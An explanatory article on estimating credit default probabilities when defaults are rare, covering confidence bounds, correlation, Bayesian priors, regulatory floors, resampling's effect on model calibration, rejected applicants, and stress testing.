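Both parts follow a standard normal distribution, and a standard normal variable falls below $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ with probability $p$. The weights keep the variance of the sum at 1, so the long-run default probability is still $p$. The asset correlation $\rho$ determines how much weight the common part gets. When $\rho$ is 0, borrowers default independently, and when it is near 1, they nearly all default or survive together.

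Grigutis (2023), in *Probabilistic Overview of Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, sets out the assumptions behind the formula in detail. The main one is that borrowers are independent once the state of the economy is fixed. In a year with a given $S$, each borrower therefore has the same default probability:

$$p(S) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)-\sqrt{\rho}\,S}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right)$$

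With a long-run probability of 1% and a correlation of 12%, a borrower's default probability is 0.66% in a typical year ($S=0$), 4.1% in a very bad one ($S=-2$) and 0.06% in a very good one ($S=2$). A portfolio of 800 such borrowers would nearly always have defaults in the very bad year, but would have a 60% chance of none in the very good one.

A clean record may therefore mean only that the economy did well. To calculate the bound, Pluto and Tasche average the chance of a clean record over all possible values of $S$. They use a correlation of 12%, the lowest value for companies in the Basel rules at the time. With this correlation, the 90% bounds for the three grades rise from 0.29% to 0.86%, from 0.33% to 0.96%, and from 0.76% to 1.89%. The effect is stronger at higher confidence levels. For grade A, correlation raises the 50% bound only from 0.09% to 0.15%, but the 99.9% bound from 0.86%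 to 5.29%.

Tasche repeats the calculation with higher correlations, for a portfolio of 1,000 borrowers with one default. The 90% bound is 0.39% if defaults are independent, 1.94% at a correlation of 18% and 2.91% at 24%. The Basel rules he cites allow values from 12% to 24% for companies, and he sees no convincing reason to choose one over another. One year of data isn't enough to determine the correlation either, since it contains only one value of $S$.

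For the same reason, adding loans from the same year provides less information than adding years of data. The table compares two ways to collect five times as much data as the original 800 clean borrower-years. The five-year figure with correlation comes from Pluto and Tasche, who assume a correlation of 0.3 between the common part in one year and the next. The single-year figure for 4,000 borrowers comes from applying their formula.

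| Record without defaults | 90% bound, independent defaults | 90% bound, correlation of 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 800 borrowers, one year | 0.29% | 0.86% |
| 4,000 borrowers, one year | 0.06% | 0.24% |
| 800 borrowers, five years | 0.06% | 0.11% |

Even an unlimited number of loans would leave the long-run default probability uncertain. Suppose a lender has so many loans that it can measure this year's default rate exactly, at 0.1%. With a correlation of 12%, the 90% upper bound on the long-run probability is still 0.7%, because the lender can't tell whether this was a typical year or an unusually good one.

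An upper bound calculated from a few good years can be far too low. From 1992 to 1997, Moody's investment-grade companies went 11,876 company-years without a default. The rule of three would have given a 95% upper bound of 0.025% a year. The average default rate over the full 21 years of Moody's record was four times that, and the rate in 2002 was 0.45%, or 18 times the bound. If defaults were independent and occurred at the long-run average rate, the chance of six years without one would have been about one in 156,000.

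### Confidence levels and expert knowledge

Bankers often object that the method's bound depends on a confidence level that somebody has to choose. If defaults are independent, the bound for grade A is 0.09% at 50% confidence and 0.57% at 99%, from the same 800 borrowers. According to Tasche, the UK's Financial Services Authority, which then supervised British banks, required them to use an upper confidence bound but let each bank choose the confidence level.

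Pluto and Tasche favour moderate confidence levels. They point out that a bound at such a level is about as likely to be too low as the usual alternative, an average of past default rates. A high confidence level can also lead a bank to overprice loans, and a bank that prices a loan as though the borrower were six times as risky as she is will lose her to a competitor. The right level depends on the use. A confidence level near 50% may suit the pricing of loans, while a regulator worried about the bank's survival would want a higher one.

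Critics also object that the bounds ignore what lenders know. A loan officer who has dealt with shipping companies for 20 years may have good reason to think a 2% default probability is absurd. Pluto and Tasche deliberately left such knowledge out because a portfolio with few defaults offers no data to check it against.

Nicholas Kiefer, one of the critics who found the method too conservative, proposed asking experts for a prior and updating it with the defaults. This removes the confidence level but makes the result depend on the experts. Other researchers replaced their judgement with a uniform prior or one fitted to data, as Tasche recounts. With a uniform prior and independent defaults, the average of the updated distribution is

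$$\hat{p} = \frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

for $k$ defaults among $n$ borrowers. One default among 1,000 gives 0.20%, between the 50% bound of 0.17% and the 75% bound of 0.27%.

Tasche also shows that a bank that rejects priors as subjective can get the same bound as a Bayesian who uses one. When defaults are independent, the Pluto–Tasche bound at 90% confidence is exactly the value that a Bayesian would be 90% certain the default probability lies below, if her prior leaned slightly towards high default probabilities.

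The choice of prior matters much more when defaults are correlated, because the data then contain less information about the default rate. The next table gives Tasche's estimates for one default among 1,000 borrowers at a correlation of 18%.

| Method | Estimated default probability |
|---|---|
| Observed rate | 0.10% |
| 50% upper bound | 0.38% |
| 75% upper bound | 0.94% |
| 90% upper bound | 1.94% |
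| Uniform prior from 0 to 1% | 0.47% |
| Uniform prior from 0 to 10% | 1.61% |
| Uniform prior from 0 to 100% | 1.70% |

Tasche recommends a uniform prior from 0 to 10%, which he finds suitably cautious and which removes the need to choose a confidence level. But a banker who is sure that the default rate is below 1% gets an estimate less than a third as high. People must therefore agree on the prior's upper limit instead of a confidence level, which may be easier because experts can say more about plausible default rates than about the right confidence level.

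### Floors, margins and model-risk guidance

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets minimum default probabilities in the Basel Framework, which it writes for national regulators to adopt. The current *IRB approach* sets the minimum at 0.05% for most loans and 0.1% for credit cards and similar accounts on which customers carry a balance. Loans to governments have no minimum. A 2019 version set the minimum for loans to companies and banks at 0.03%.

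These floors prevent extremely low estimates, but they don't replace an upper bound. The 90% bound for grade A is almost six times the 0.05% floor, even if defaults are independent. In the Moody's example, the floor would have raised the analyst's estimate from 0.025% to 0.05%, which is still half the long-run average.

The BIS rules also require banks to add a margin of conservatism to their estimates, and a larger one where the data are poor or the likely errors are greater, but they don't give a formula for it. They require at least five years of data with a representative mix of good and bad years. This addresses correlation more directly than requiring more loans would. Data from 1992 to 1997 would have met the five-year minimum but not the requirement for bad years.

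Banks have to follow these rules only where national law adopts them. Grant Thornton's *The Tower of Basel III*, a consultancy's comparison of the EU, the UK and the US, calls their adoption "fragmented". In the EU, the Capital Requirements Regulation makes the 0.05% and 0.1% floors law. The European Banking Authority's guidelines tell banks to add margins for statistical uncertainty, poor data and changes in lending standards.

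In April 2026, three US bank regulators replaced their main guidance on models with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026). They expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance covers statistical models and AI models that are neither generative nor agentic, so it applies to a typical machine-learning credit model but not to a chatbot that advises loan officers. It describes comparing a model's predictions with real outcomes as part of sound validation, and suggests adjusting or rebuilding models whose errors keep exceeding the bank's own thresholds.

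The guidance sets no minimum default probability and no enforceable standard. Regulators won't criticize a bank solely for ignoring it, but they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the regulators also withdrew a 1997 guide for examiners on credit scoring models. In a portfolio with few defaults, comparing a model's predictions with outcomes will seldom reveal a problem.

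### Machine-learning models and invented defaults

Machine-learning models can find patterns that older scoring methods miss, and researchers often judge them by how well they rank borrowers. Better ranking doesn't show that a model is better calibrated, especially in the safest grades, where errors barely affect overall measures. The Brier score, a common measure, averages the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a default and 0 otherwise. Predicting 0.05% for borrowers whose true probability is 0.5% adds only 0.00002 per borrower. Predicting 25% when the true probability is 20% adds 0.0025, over 100 times as much. A new model can therefore improve the overall score while understating the best borrowers' risk by a factor of ten.

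Public datasets are usually too small to show such an error. *A comparative analysis of machine learning algorithms for predicting probabilities of default* (2025) uses a standard set of 5,960 loans. Of these, 3,364 have complete records, and 300 of those ended in default. If a fifth of the complete records serve as test data, the safest tenth of the test data contains about 67 loans. Even if none of them defaulted, the 95% upper bound on their default rate would be 4.4%, which is far too high to distinguish a default probability of 0.05% from one of 0.5%. Detecting a doubling of the default probability from 0.05% to 0.1% takes about 20,000 loans, assuming defaults are independent.

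The same study balances its data with SMOTE, a popular technique that creates artificial defaulters by blending the characteristics of similar real ones, so that the model does not ignore the rare outcome. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025), which tests how many artificial defaulters to add, argues that standard algorithms favor overall accuracy over finding defaults. If 1% of borrowers default, a model that approves everyone is 99% accurate but finds no defaults.

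But half of the borrowers in balanced data are defaulters, and a model trained on that data learns that rate. If the true rate is 1%, balancing multiplies the odds of default by 99. For a model that learns the data perfectly, simply duplicating the defaulters changes the predictions as follows.

| True default probability | Prediction after balancing |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 92% |

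The ranking is unchanged, but a borrower with a 0.1% chance of defaulting this year now appears to have a 9% chance. Here the lender can recover the correct figures by dividing the predicted odds by 99. SMOTE is harder to undo because it also changes the characteristics of the defaulters in the data. If some borrowers default because of high debts and others because of unstable incomes, blending the two groups can create artificial defaulters with moderate debts and fairly stable incomes, even though real borrowers like that may seldom default.

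*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) measured this effect on five datasets, using two types of model that combine many decision trees. Calibration worsened steadily as the share of artificial cases rose. The odds correction repaired predictions after undersampling, which balances the data by discarding cases of the common outcome, but failed after SMOTE. Lenders who use SMOTE therefore need to recalibrate the model against real outcomes, but the safest grades have few defaults to use for this.

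The evidence from medicine is similar. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review, describes a comparison by Yang and colleagues on ten clinical datasets with more than 600,000 patients. SMOTE and random resampling did not consistently improve ranking, and they consistently worsened calibration. In an earlier study of logistic regression, by Goorbergh and colleagues, balancing the data caught more of the rare cases, but no more than lowering the alarm threshold did. A lender can get the same effect without balancing its data by refusing applicants whose predicted probability of default is above, say, 5% instead of 50%.

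The distortion seen in patient data also affects loan data, because it comes from changing the share of rare outcomes. Few users of the technique would have noticed the distortion, since none of the 71 empirical studies in the review's sample reports a measure of calibration.

A bank could use machine learning only to rank borrowers, and take the probabilities from the Pluto–Tasche method. It would train the model on the original data, divide borrowers into grades by their scores, and calculate each grade's bound from pooled defaults over several years. Errors in the model's predicted probabilities would not invalidate the bounds as long as the grades were in the right order. To show that the order was right, the bank would still need data on defaults from its own riskier grades or from other lenders.

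## Rejected applicants and recession losses

Loan records contain no outcomes for refused applicants and cover very few recessions, so they are especially poor evidence about mistaken refusals and extreme losses. A lender can estimate how many refusals were mistaken by lending to a random sample of refused applicants, but no lender can observe enough recessions to measure how often extreme losses occur.

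### What the records leave open

Suppose 100,000 people apply for a loan, the lender approves 70,000, and 2,100 of those (3%) default. If none of the 30,000 refused applicants would have defaulted, the default rate across all applicants is 2.1%. If all of them would have defaulted, it is 32.1%. The lender's records are consistent with any rate from 2.1% to 32.1%. They are also consistent with any share of refusals, from 0 to 100%, being mistaken, meaning that the applicant would have repaid.

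Statisticians call such data selective labels because the outcome, or label, exists only for the cases the decision-maker accepted. With ten times as many applicants, the lender could estimate the 3% more precisely, but the range would still be 30 percentage points wide. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) examines 390,644 applications made in 2012 to LendingClub, a US online lender. Only 53,367 led to loans with a known outcome, so the default rate of all applicants could lie anywhere in a range 86 percentage points wide.

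Narrowing the range requires an assumption about the refused applicants. Mansouri limits how far their odds of default can differ from those of accepted applicants with the same recorded characteristics. If accepted applicants default with probability $p$ and the odds can differ by at most a factor of $\Gamma$, the highest possible default probability for the refused is

$$q_{\max} = \frac{\Gamma p}{1-p+\Gamma p}$$

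The table applies this limit, and the matching lower one, to the 100,000 applicants, as if they all had the same recorded characteristics.

| Largest difference in odds | Default rate of refused applicants | Default rate of all applicants | Mistaken refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 3% | 97% |
| Factor of 2 | 1.5–5.8% | 2.6–3.8% | 94–98% |
| Factor of 10 | 0.3–23.6% | 2.2–9.2% | 76–99.7% |
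| No limit | 0–100% | 2.1–32.1% | 0–100% |

The loan records can't show which row is right, so the limit has to come from other evidence.

A high share of the applicants rejected by a good credit model may be people who would have repaid. If every applicant in a large group has a 20% chance of default, about four in five would repay, but a lender could still lose money on the group. A better model could prevent only the rejections of applicants whose true default probability is below the lender's cut-off.

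### Filling in the missing outcomes

Lenders often estimate whether refused applicants would have repaid, a practice known as reject inference. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) lists three common approaches. A lender can extrapolate from accepted applicants to refused ones, give more weight to accepted applicants who resemble refused ones, or add refused applicants to the data with guessed outcomes.

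The simplest versions assume that accepted and refused applicants with the same recorded characteristics default equally often. That is plausible if a computer made every decision from the recorded data alone, but doubtful if staff sometimes overrode it, for example because they knew of a court judgment missing from the data. The lender also needs some accepted applicants who resemble the refused ones. In the LendingClub data, none of the 180,903 applicants with credit scores below 660 got a loan, so any estimate for them is extrapolation.

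Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) could test these methods in *Fighting Sampling Bias* because Monedo, an online lender, had approved 1,967 applicants in Spain at random. Of these applicants, 66% defaulted, compared with 39% of those Monedo had accepted in the usual way. The researchers trained models on the ordinary loans, with different methods of accounting for the refused applicants, and used each model to pick the safest 20% to 40% of the random sample.

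| Treatment of refused applicants in training | Defaulters among those picked |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 23.9% |
| Count them all as defaulters | 31.4% |
| Guess their outcomes from credit bureau scores | 25.1% |
| Assume they are riskier than accepted applicants with the same score | 24.0% |
| Model the effect of unrecorded factors on approval (Heckman model) | 23.8% |
| Give more weight to accepted applicants who resemble them | 23.5% |
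| Add only those whose outcome a simple model predicts confidently | 22.1% |

The best method would prevent about 180 more defaults per 10,000 loans than leaving out the refused applicants. Kozodoi and colleagues developed that method, so an independent test would be useful, but they call reject inference's potential modest. In their simulations, the Heckman model did better than their method once staff overrode more than 20% of the computer's decisions.

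Leaving out refused applicants does more damage when a lender tests a model. In one simulation, a test on accepted applicants predicted that 1.4% of the people a model picked would default, but 21% of those it picked from new applicants did. To correct such tests, Kozodoi and colleagues give each refused applicant a random outcome based on an estimated default probability, measure the model's performance on all applicants, and average the results over many repetitions. On the Monedo data, this reduced the typical error in the predicted share of defaulters from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3. The correction still depends on the estimated probabilities, although in simulations even quite poor estimates gave better results than ignoring refused applicants.

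Testing only on accepted applicants can also lead a lender to choose the wrong model. Mansouri compared three models by their average error in the worst 5% of cases. The model that ranked best on LendingClub's accepted applicants ranked worst on his estimates for all applicants.

### Comparing lenient and strict loan officers

Differences between decision-makers can provide some of the missing outcomes. Suppose a lender randomly assigns each applicant to either a lenient or a strict loan officer. Out of every 100 applicants assigned to each, the lenient officer approves 90, of whom 3.6 default on average, and the strict officer approves 60, of whom 1.2 default.

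Random assignment means the two groups would have the same default rate if everyone got a loan. Only ten outcomes in 100 are missing from the lenient officer's record, so that rate must be between 3.6% and 13.6%. The strict officer's 40 refused applicants must therefore include between 2.4 and 12.4 who would have defaulted. The other 27.6 to 37.6 would have repaid, so between 69% and 94% of the refusals were mistaken. Based on the strict officer's record alone, that share could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

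The calculation fails if the lender sends difficult cases to its more experienced officer, or if one officer's loans are cheaper and so easier to repay. Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, work out when comparisons between decision-makers determine a model's error rate exactly, and derive the tightest possible bounds for the other cases.

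A lender that leaves every decision to one model has no lenient loan officer. If it relaxed its cut-off at some point, its later loans would show how well some previously refused applicants repay. But the mix of applicants and the economy may have changed at the same time.

### Loans from other lenders

Credit bureau records can show whether refused applicants borrowed elsewhere and repaid. Suppose 12,000 of the 30,000 refused applicants borrowed elsewhere, and 10% of them defaulted. Then 10,800 refused applicants repaid another lender, so at least 36% of the refusals were mistaken. The outcomes for the other 18,000 are unknown, so the share could be as high as 96%.

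It would be risky to assume that the 18,000 would also have a 10% default rate, since other lenders may have refused many of them too. Also, someone who defaults on an expensive loan from a second lender might have repaid a cheaper one from the first. Bureau scores can't replace these outcomes, because a score is only another prediction.

### Approving a random sample

The most direct remedy is to lend to some refused applicants chosen at random. If the lender approves 1,000 of the 30,000 and 150 default, about 85% of its refusals were mistaken, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. The default rate of all applicants is then about 6.6%. If a default costs the lender $3,000 and a repaid loan earns it $200, the experiment costs about $280,000. (These amounts are invented.)

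Monedo's sample allows a rough estimate of how many of its refusals were mistaken. The company had historically accepted 20% to 40% of applicants, and 39% of those accepted defaulted. Since the overall default rate was 66%, between 73% and 84% of refused applicants would have defaulted. About 16% to 27% of the refusals were therefore mistaken, if the random sample and the ordinary loans come from comparable periods.

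A lender that approves some applicants at random doesn't have to assume anything about how refused applicants compare with accepted ones. But it has to wait long enough for borrowers to default, and the result applies only to the economic conditions of those months. Random approval can also harm people who take on a loan they can't repay. Smaller loans would limit the harm, but they may understate the default rate on larger ones, since someone who can repay $500 may not be able to repay $5,000.

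A lender can learn more from the same number of loans by choosing some applicants more often than others. In an experiment, Mansouri hid known loan outcomes from the calculation, then revealed about 16% of them. Revealing those that mattered most to the worst prediction errors removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty about those errors, compared with 16% for a random choice. A lender would have to make loans to applicants it would otherwise refuse before it could learn their outcomes. It could approve the most informative applicants more often and weight the results to correct for this, as in importance sampling, provided that every applicant it would otherwise refuse has a known, nonzero chance of approval.

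### Errors in small groups

A model can work well for most applicants and badly for a small group, such as recent immigrants with a short credit history. The next table shows how much the lender can learn from the random sample of 1,000 about groups of different sizes, assuming it refuses 30% of each group and about 85% of those refusals are mistaken.

| Group's share of applicants | Refused applicants | In the random sample | Repaid | 95% interval for mistaken refusals |
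|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30,000 | 1,000 | 850 | 83–87% |
| 10% | 3,000 | 100 | 85 | 76–91% |
| 2% | 600 | 20 | 17 | 62–97% |
| 0.7% | 210 | 7 | 6 | 42–99.6% |

Combining characteristics quickly produces groups as small as the last one. If 10% of applicants are self-employed and 7% are over 65, only 0.7% are both, assuming the two are unrelated. Collecting 100 sampled loans from that group would take 14 years, and the lender would probably have replaced the model by then. Even approving all 210 of the group's refused applicants in one year would leave a margin of error of about 5 percentage points in the underlying rate.

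Errors that don't depend on repayment are easier to find. If staff re-examine all 210 files and find no misread foreign credit history, the 95% upper bound on the rate of that error is 1.4%.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that comparing groups only on accepted applicants leaves out any disparity among the rejected. Two groups could have the same 3% default rate among accepted applicants even if 90% of refusals were mistaken in one group and 60% in the other. A lender can compare approval rates without knowing who would repay, but a difference in those rates doesn't show which refusals were mistaken.

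The EU AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, partly because they may perpetuate discrimination (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the duties for such systems now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.

### Losses when many predictions fail together

The Basel rules base a bank's required capital on a year so bad that only one year in 1,000 is worse, known as the 99.9% level. Setting the economic factor $S$ to −3.09 in the previous section's one-factor formula gives the default rate in such a year. For loans with a long-run default probability of 2%, the rate is about 7% if the correlation $\rho$ is 0.04, the Basel value for credit cards, and about 18% if it is 0.15, the value for home mortgages. If a lender loses 60% of each defaulted loan, its losses are 4.3% of its lending at the lower correlation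 and 10.6% at the higher one. A lender with capital equal to 8% of its loans would survive the first loss but not the second.

The portfolio with a correlation of 0.15 could bankrupt the lender, but it usually looks slightly safer than the one with a correlation of 0.04. In a typical year, 1.3% of its borrowers default, compared with 1.8% in the other portfolio.

A lender could try to estimate the correlation from how much its default rate varies between years. In the one-factor model, the variance of $\Phi^{-1}$ of the yearly default rate is $\rho/(1-\rho)$. Suppose 25 independent years of data on a very large portfolio give a best estimate of 0.08 for the correlation. The 95% interval is then about 0.05 to 0.14, so the default rate at the 99.9% level could be from 8% to 17%. Even this range assumes that the formula still holds in years worse than any in the data.

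Counting extreme years directly is even less informative. The zero-failure formula gives a 95% upper bound of about 11% on the yearly probability of an extreme loss after 25 years without one. Showing that the probability is at most one in 1,000, at the same confidence level, would take 2,995 years without an extreme loss. Pooling 25-year records from 50 banks wouldn't provide 1,250 independent years, because the same recessions hit all of them.

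### The mortgage models before 2008

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy and guarantee US mortgages, held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of home loans in mid-2008. Their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), built a default model that determined part of their capital requirement. In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015) reconstructed the model's forecasts for the most common type of loan, the 30-year fixed-rate mortgage.

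The model predicted that about 0.5% of these loans would default within two years. The actual rate was about 2.0% at the end of 2007 and 2.5% in 2008. Frame and colleagues gave the model the true later house prices and interest rates, so a surprise fall in house prices can't explain the gap.

OFHEO had fitted the model to loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never refitted it. In the older data, people who borrowed more than 90% of their home's value were about four times as likely to default as those who borrowed less than 60%. By the end of 2008, refitting the model raised that ratio to 16. Refitting it every quarter would have halved the forecast errors after 2006. The original data covered many loans, but they couldn't show how lending would change after 1997.

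OFHEO used the model in a stress test of whether the companies could survive ten bad years. Both passed in all 24 quarters in which the rule applied, and some prominent economists had called the risk of insolvency "effectively zero" for companies that met the standard. The government took control of both companies in September 2008, and they eventually received $187.5 billion from the US Treasury.

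The scenario was also too mild. House prices in it rose for the first two and a half years and then fell by 11%, while actual prices fell by 18%. Frame and colleagues calculate that a test using the actual fall in prices and a regularly updated model with more data on borrowers would have revealed the shortage of capital at the end of 2006. They don't think the mild scenario alone proves the test was bad, since preparing for every conceivable disaster could cost more than it is worth. The test also left out future lending, although loans made in 2007 and 2008 caused most of the damage.

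OFHEO's model was a conventional regression, but a machine-learning model fitted to calm years can fail in the same way. Many lenders that rely on machine learning started after 2008, and the shocks since then have been unusual. During the pandemic, US unemployment rose sharply, but government payments and payment holidays kept many borrowers from defaulting. When interest rates rose in 2022 and 2023, much of that support had ended, but unemployment stayed low. A model that predicted defaults well in both periods could still fail in a long recession with high unemployment and little government help.

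### Stress tests

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, now tests large banks every year. According to its *2026 June Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test* (2026), banks supply data on their finances and risks, the Fed writes a scenario, and its models project each bank's losses, income and capital. Global Finance's *US Banks Ace Fed's 2026 Stress Test* (2026) reports that the 2026 scenario had unemployment at 10%, house prices down 30% and commercial property prices down 39%.

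The Federal Reserve (2026) projected that total losses would exceed $708 billion and that every bank would stay above its minimum capital requirement. The Asian Banker's *All 32 US banks pass Fed stress test as higher rate assumptions* reports loan losses of $625 billion. In the stress test, the banks' combined capital ratio, which compares shareholders' capital with assets weighted by risk, fell from 12.8% to 11.2%.

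A stress test estimates the loss in a given scenario, but not how likely that scenario is. A bank's yearly probability of failure is the sum, over all possible scenarios, of each scenario's probability times the chance that the bank would fail in it. The Fed's test provides evidence about the chance of failure in one severe scenario, which helps identify weak banks before such a recession happens. But passing doesn't show that a bank's yearly probability of failure is below 1 in 1,000, and the projected losses depend on models that could be as wrong as OFHEO's.

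The result can also improve without loans becoming safer. The capital ratio fell by 1.6 percentage points in the 2026 test, compared with 1.8 in 2025. The Federal Reserve's *Accessibility Tables* show that larger loan losses made the result 0.2 points worse, while higher projected interest income improved it by 0.5. The Asian Banker attributes the milder result to the scenario's design, not to better credit quality.

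The Federal Reserve (2026) adopted new rules for the stress test on 30 September. The vote was six to one, according to Campbell (2026) in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. The Fed will ask for public comment each year on its scenarios and on major changes to its models. From 2028 it will also base capital requirements on the average of a bank's last two results.

The Fed expects the changes to make requirements about 50% less volatile from year to year, according to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade de teste*. Averaging two years' results would achieve that by itself if the results were independent, but it would also delay the response to real deterioration. If a bank's projected loss of capital rises from 2% to 4%, the average in the first year is only 3%.

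Michael Barr, the Fed governor who voted against the rules, said they would significantly weaken the test and leave it lacking credibility. OFHEO's experience gives some reason to worry about the consultation on models. The law required OFHEO to publish its model in full, and Frame and colleagues suggest that this made the model cumbersome to update. The Fed will avoid the same problem only if consultation doesn't stop it from correcting its models quickly when borrowers' behaviour changes.
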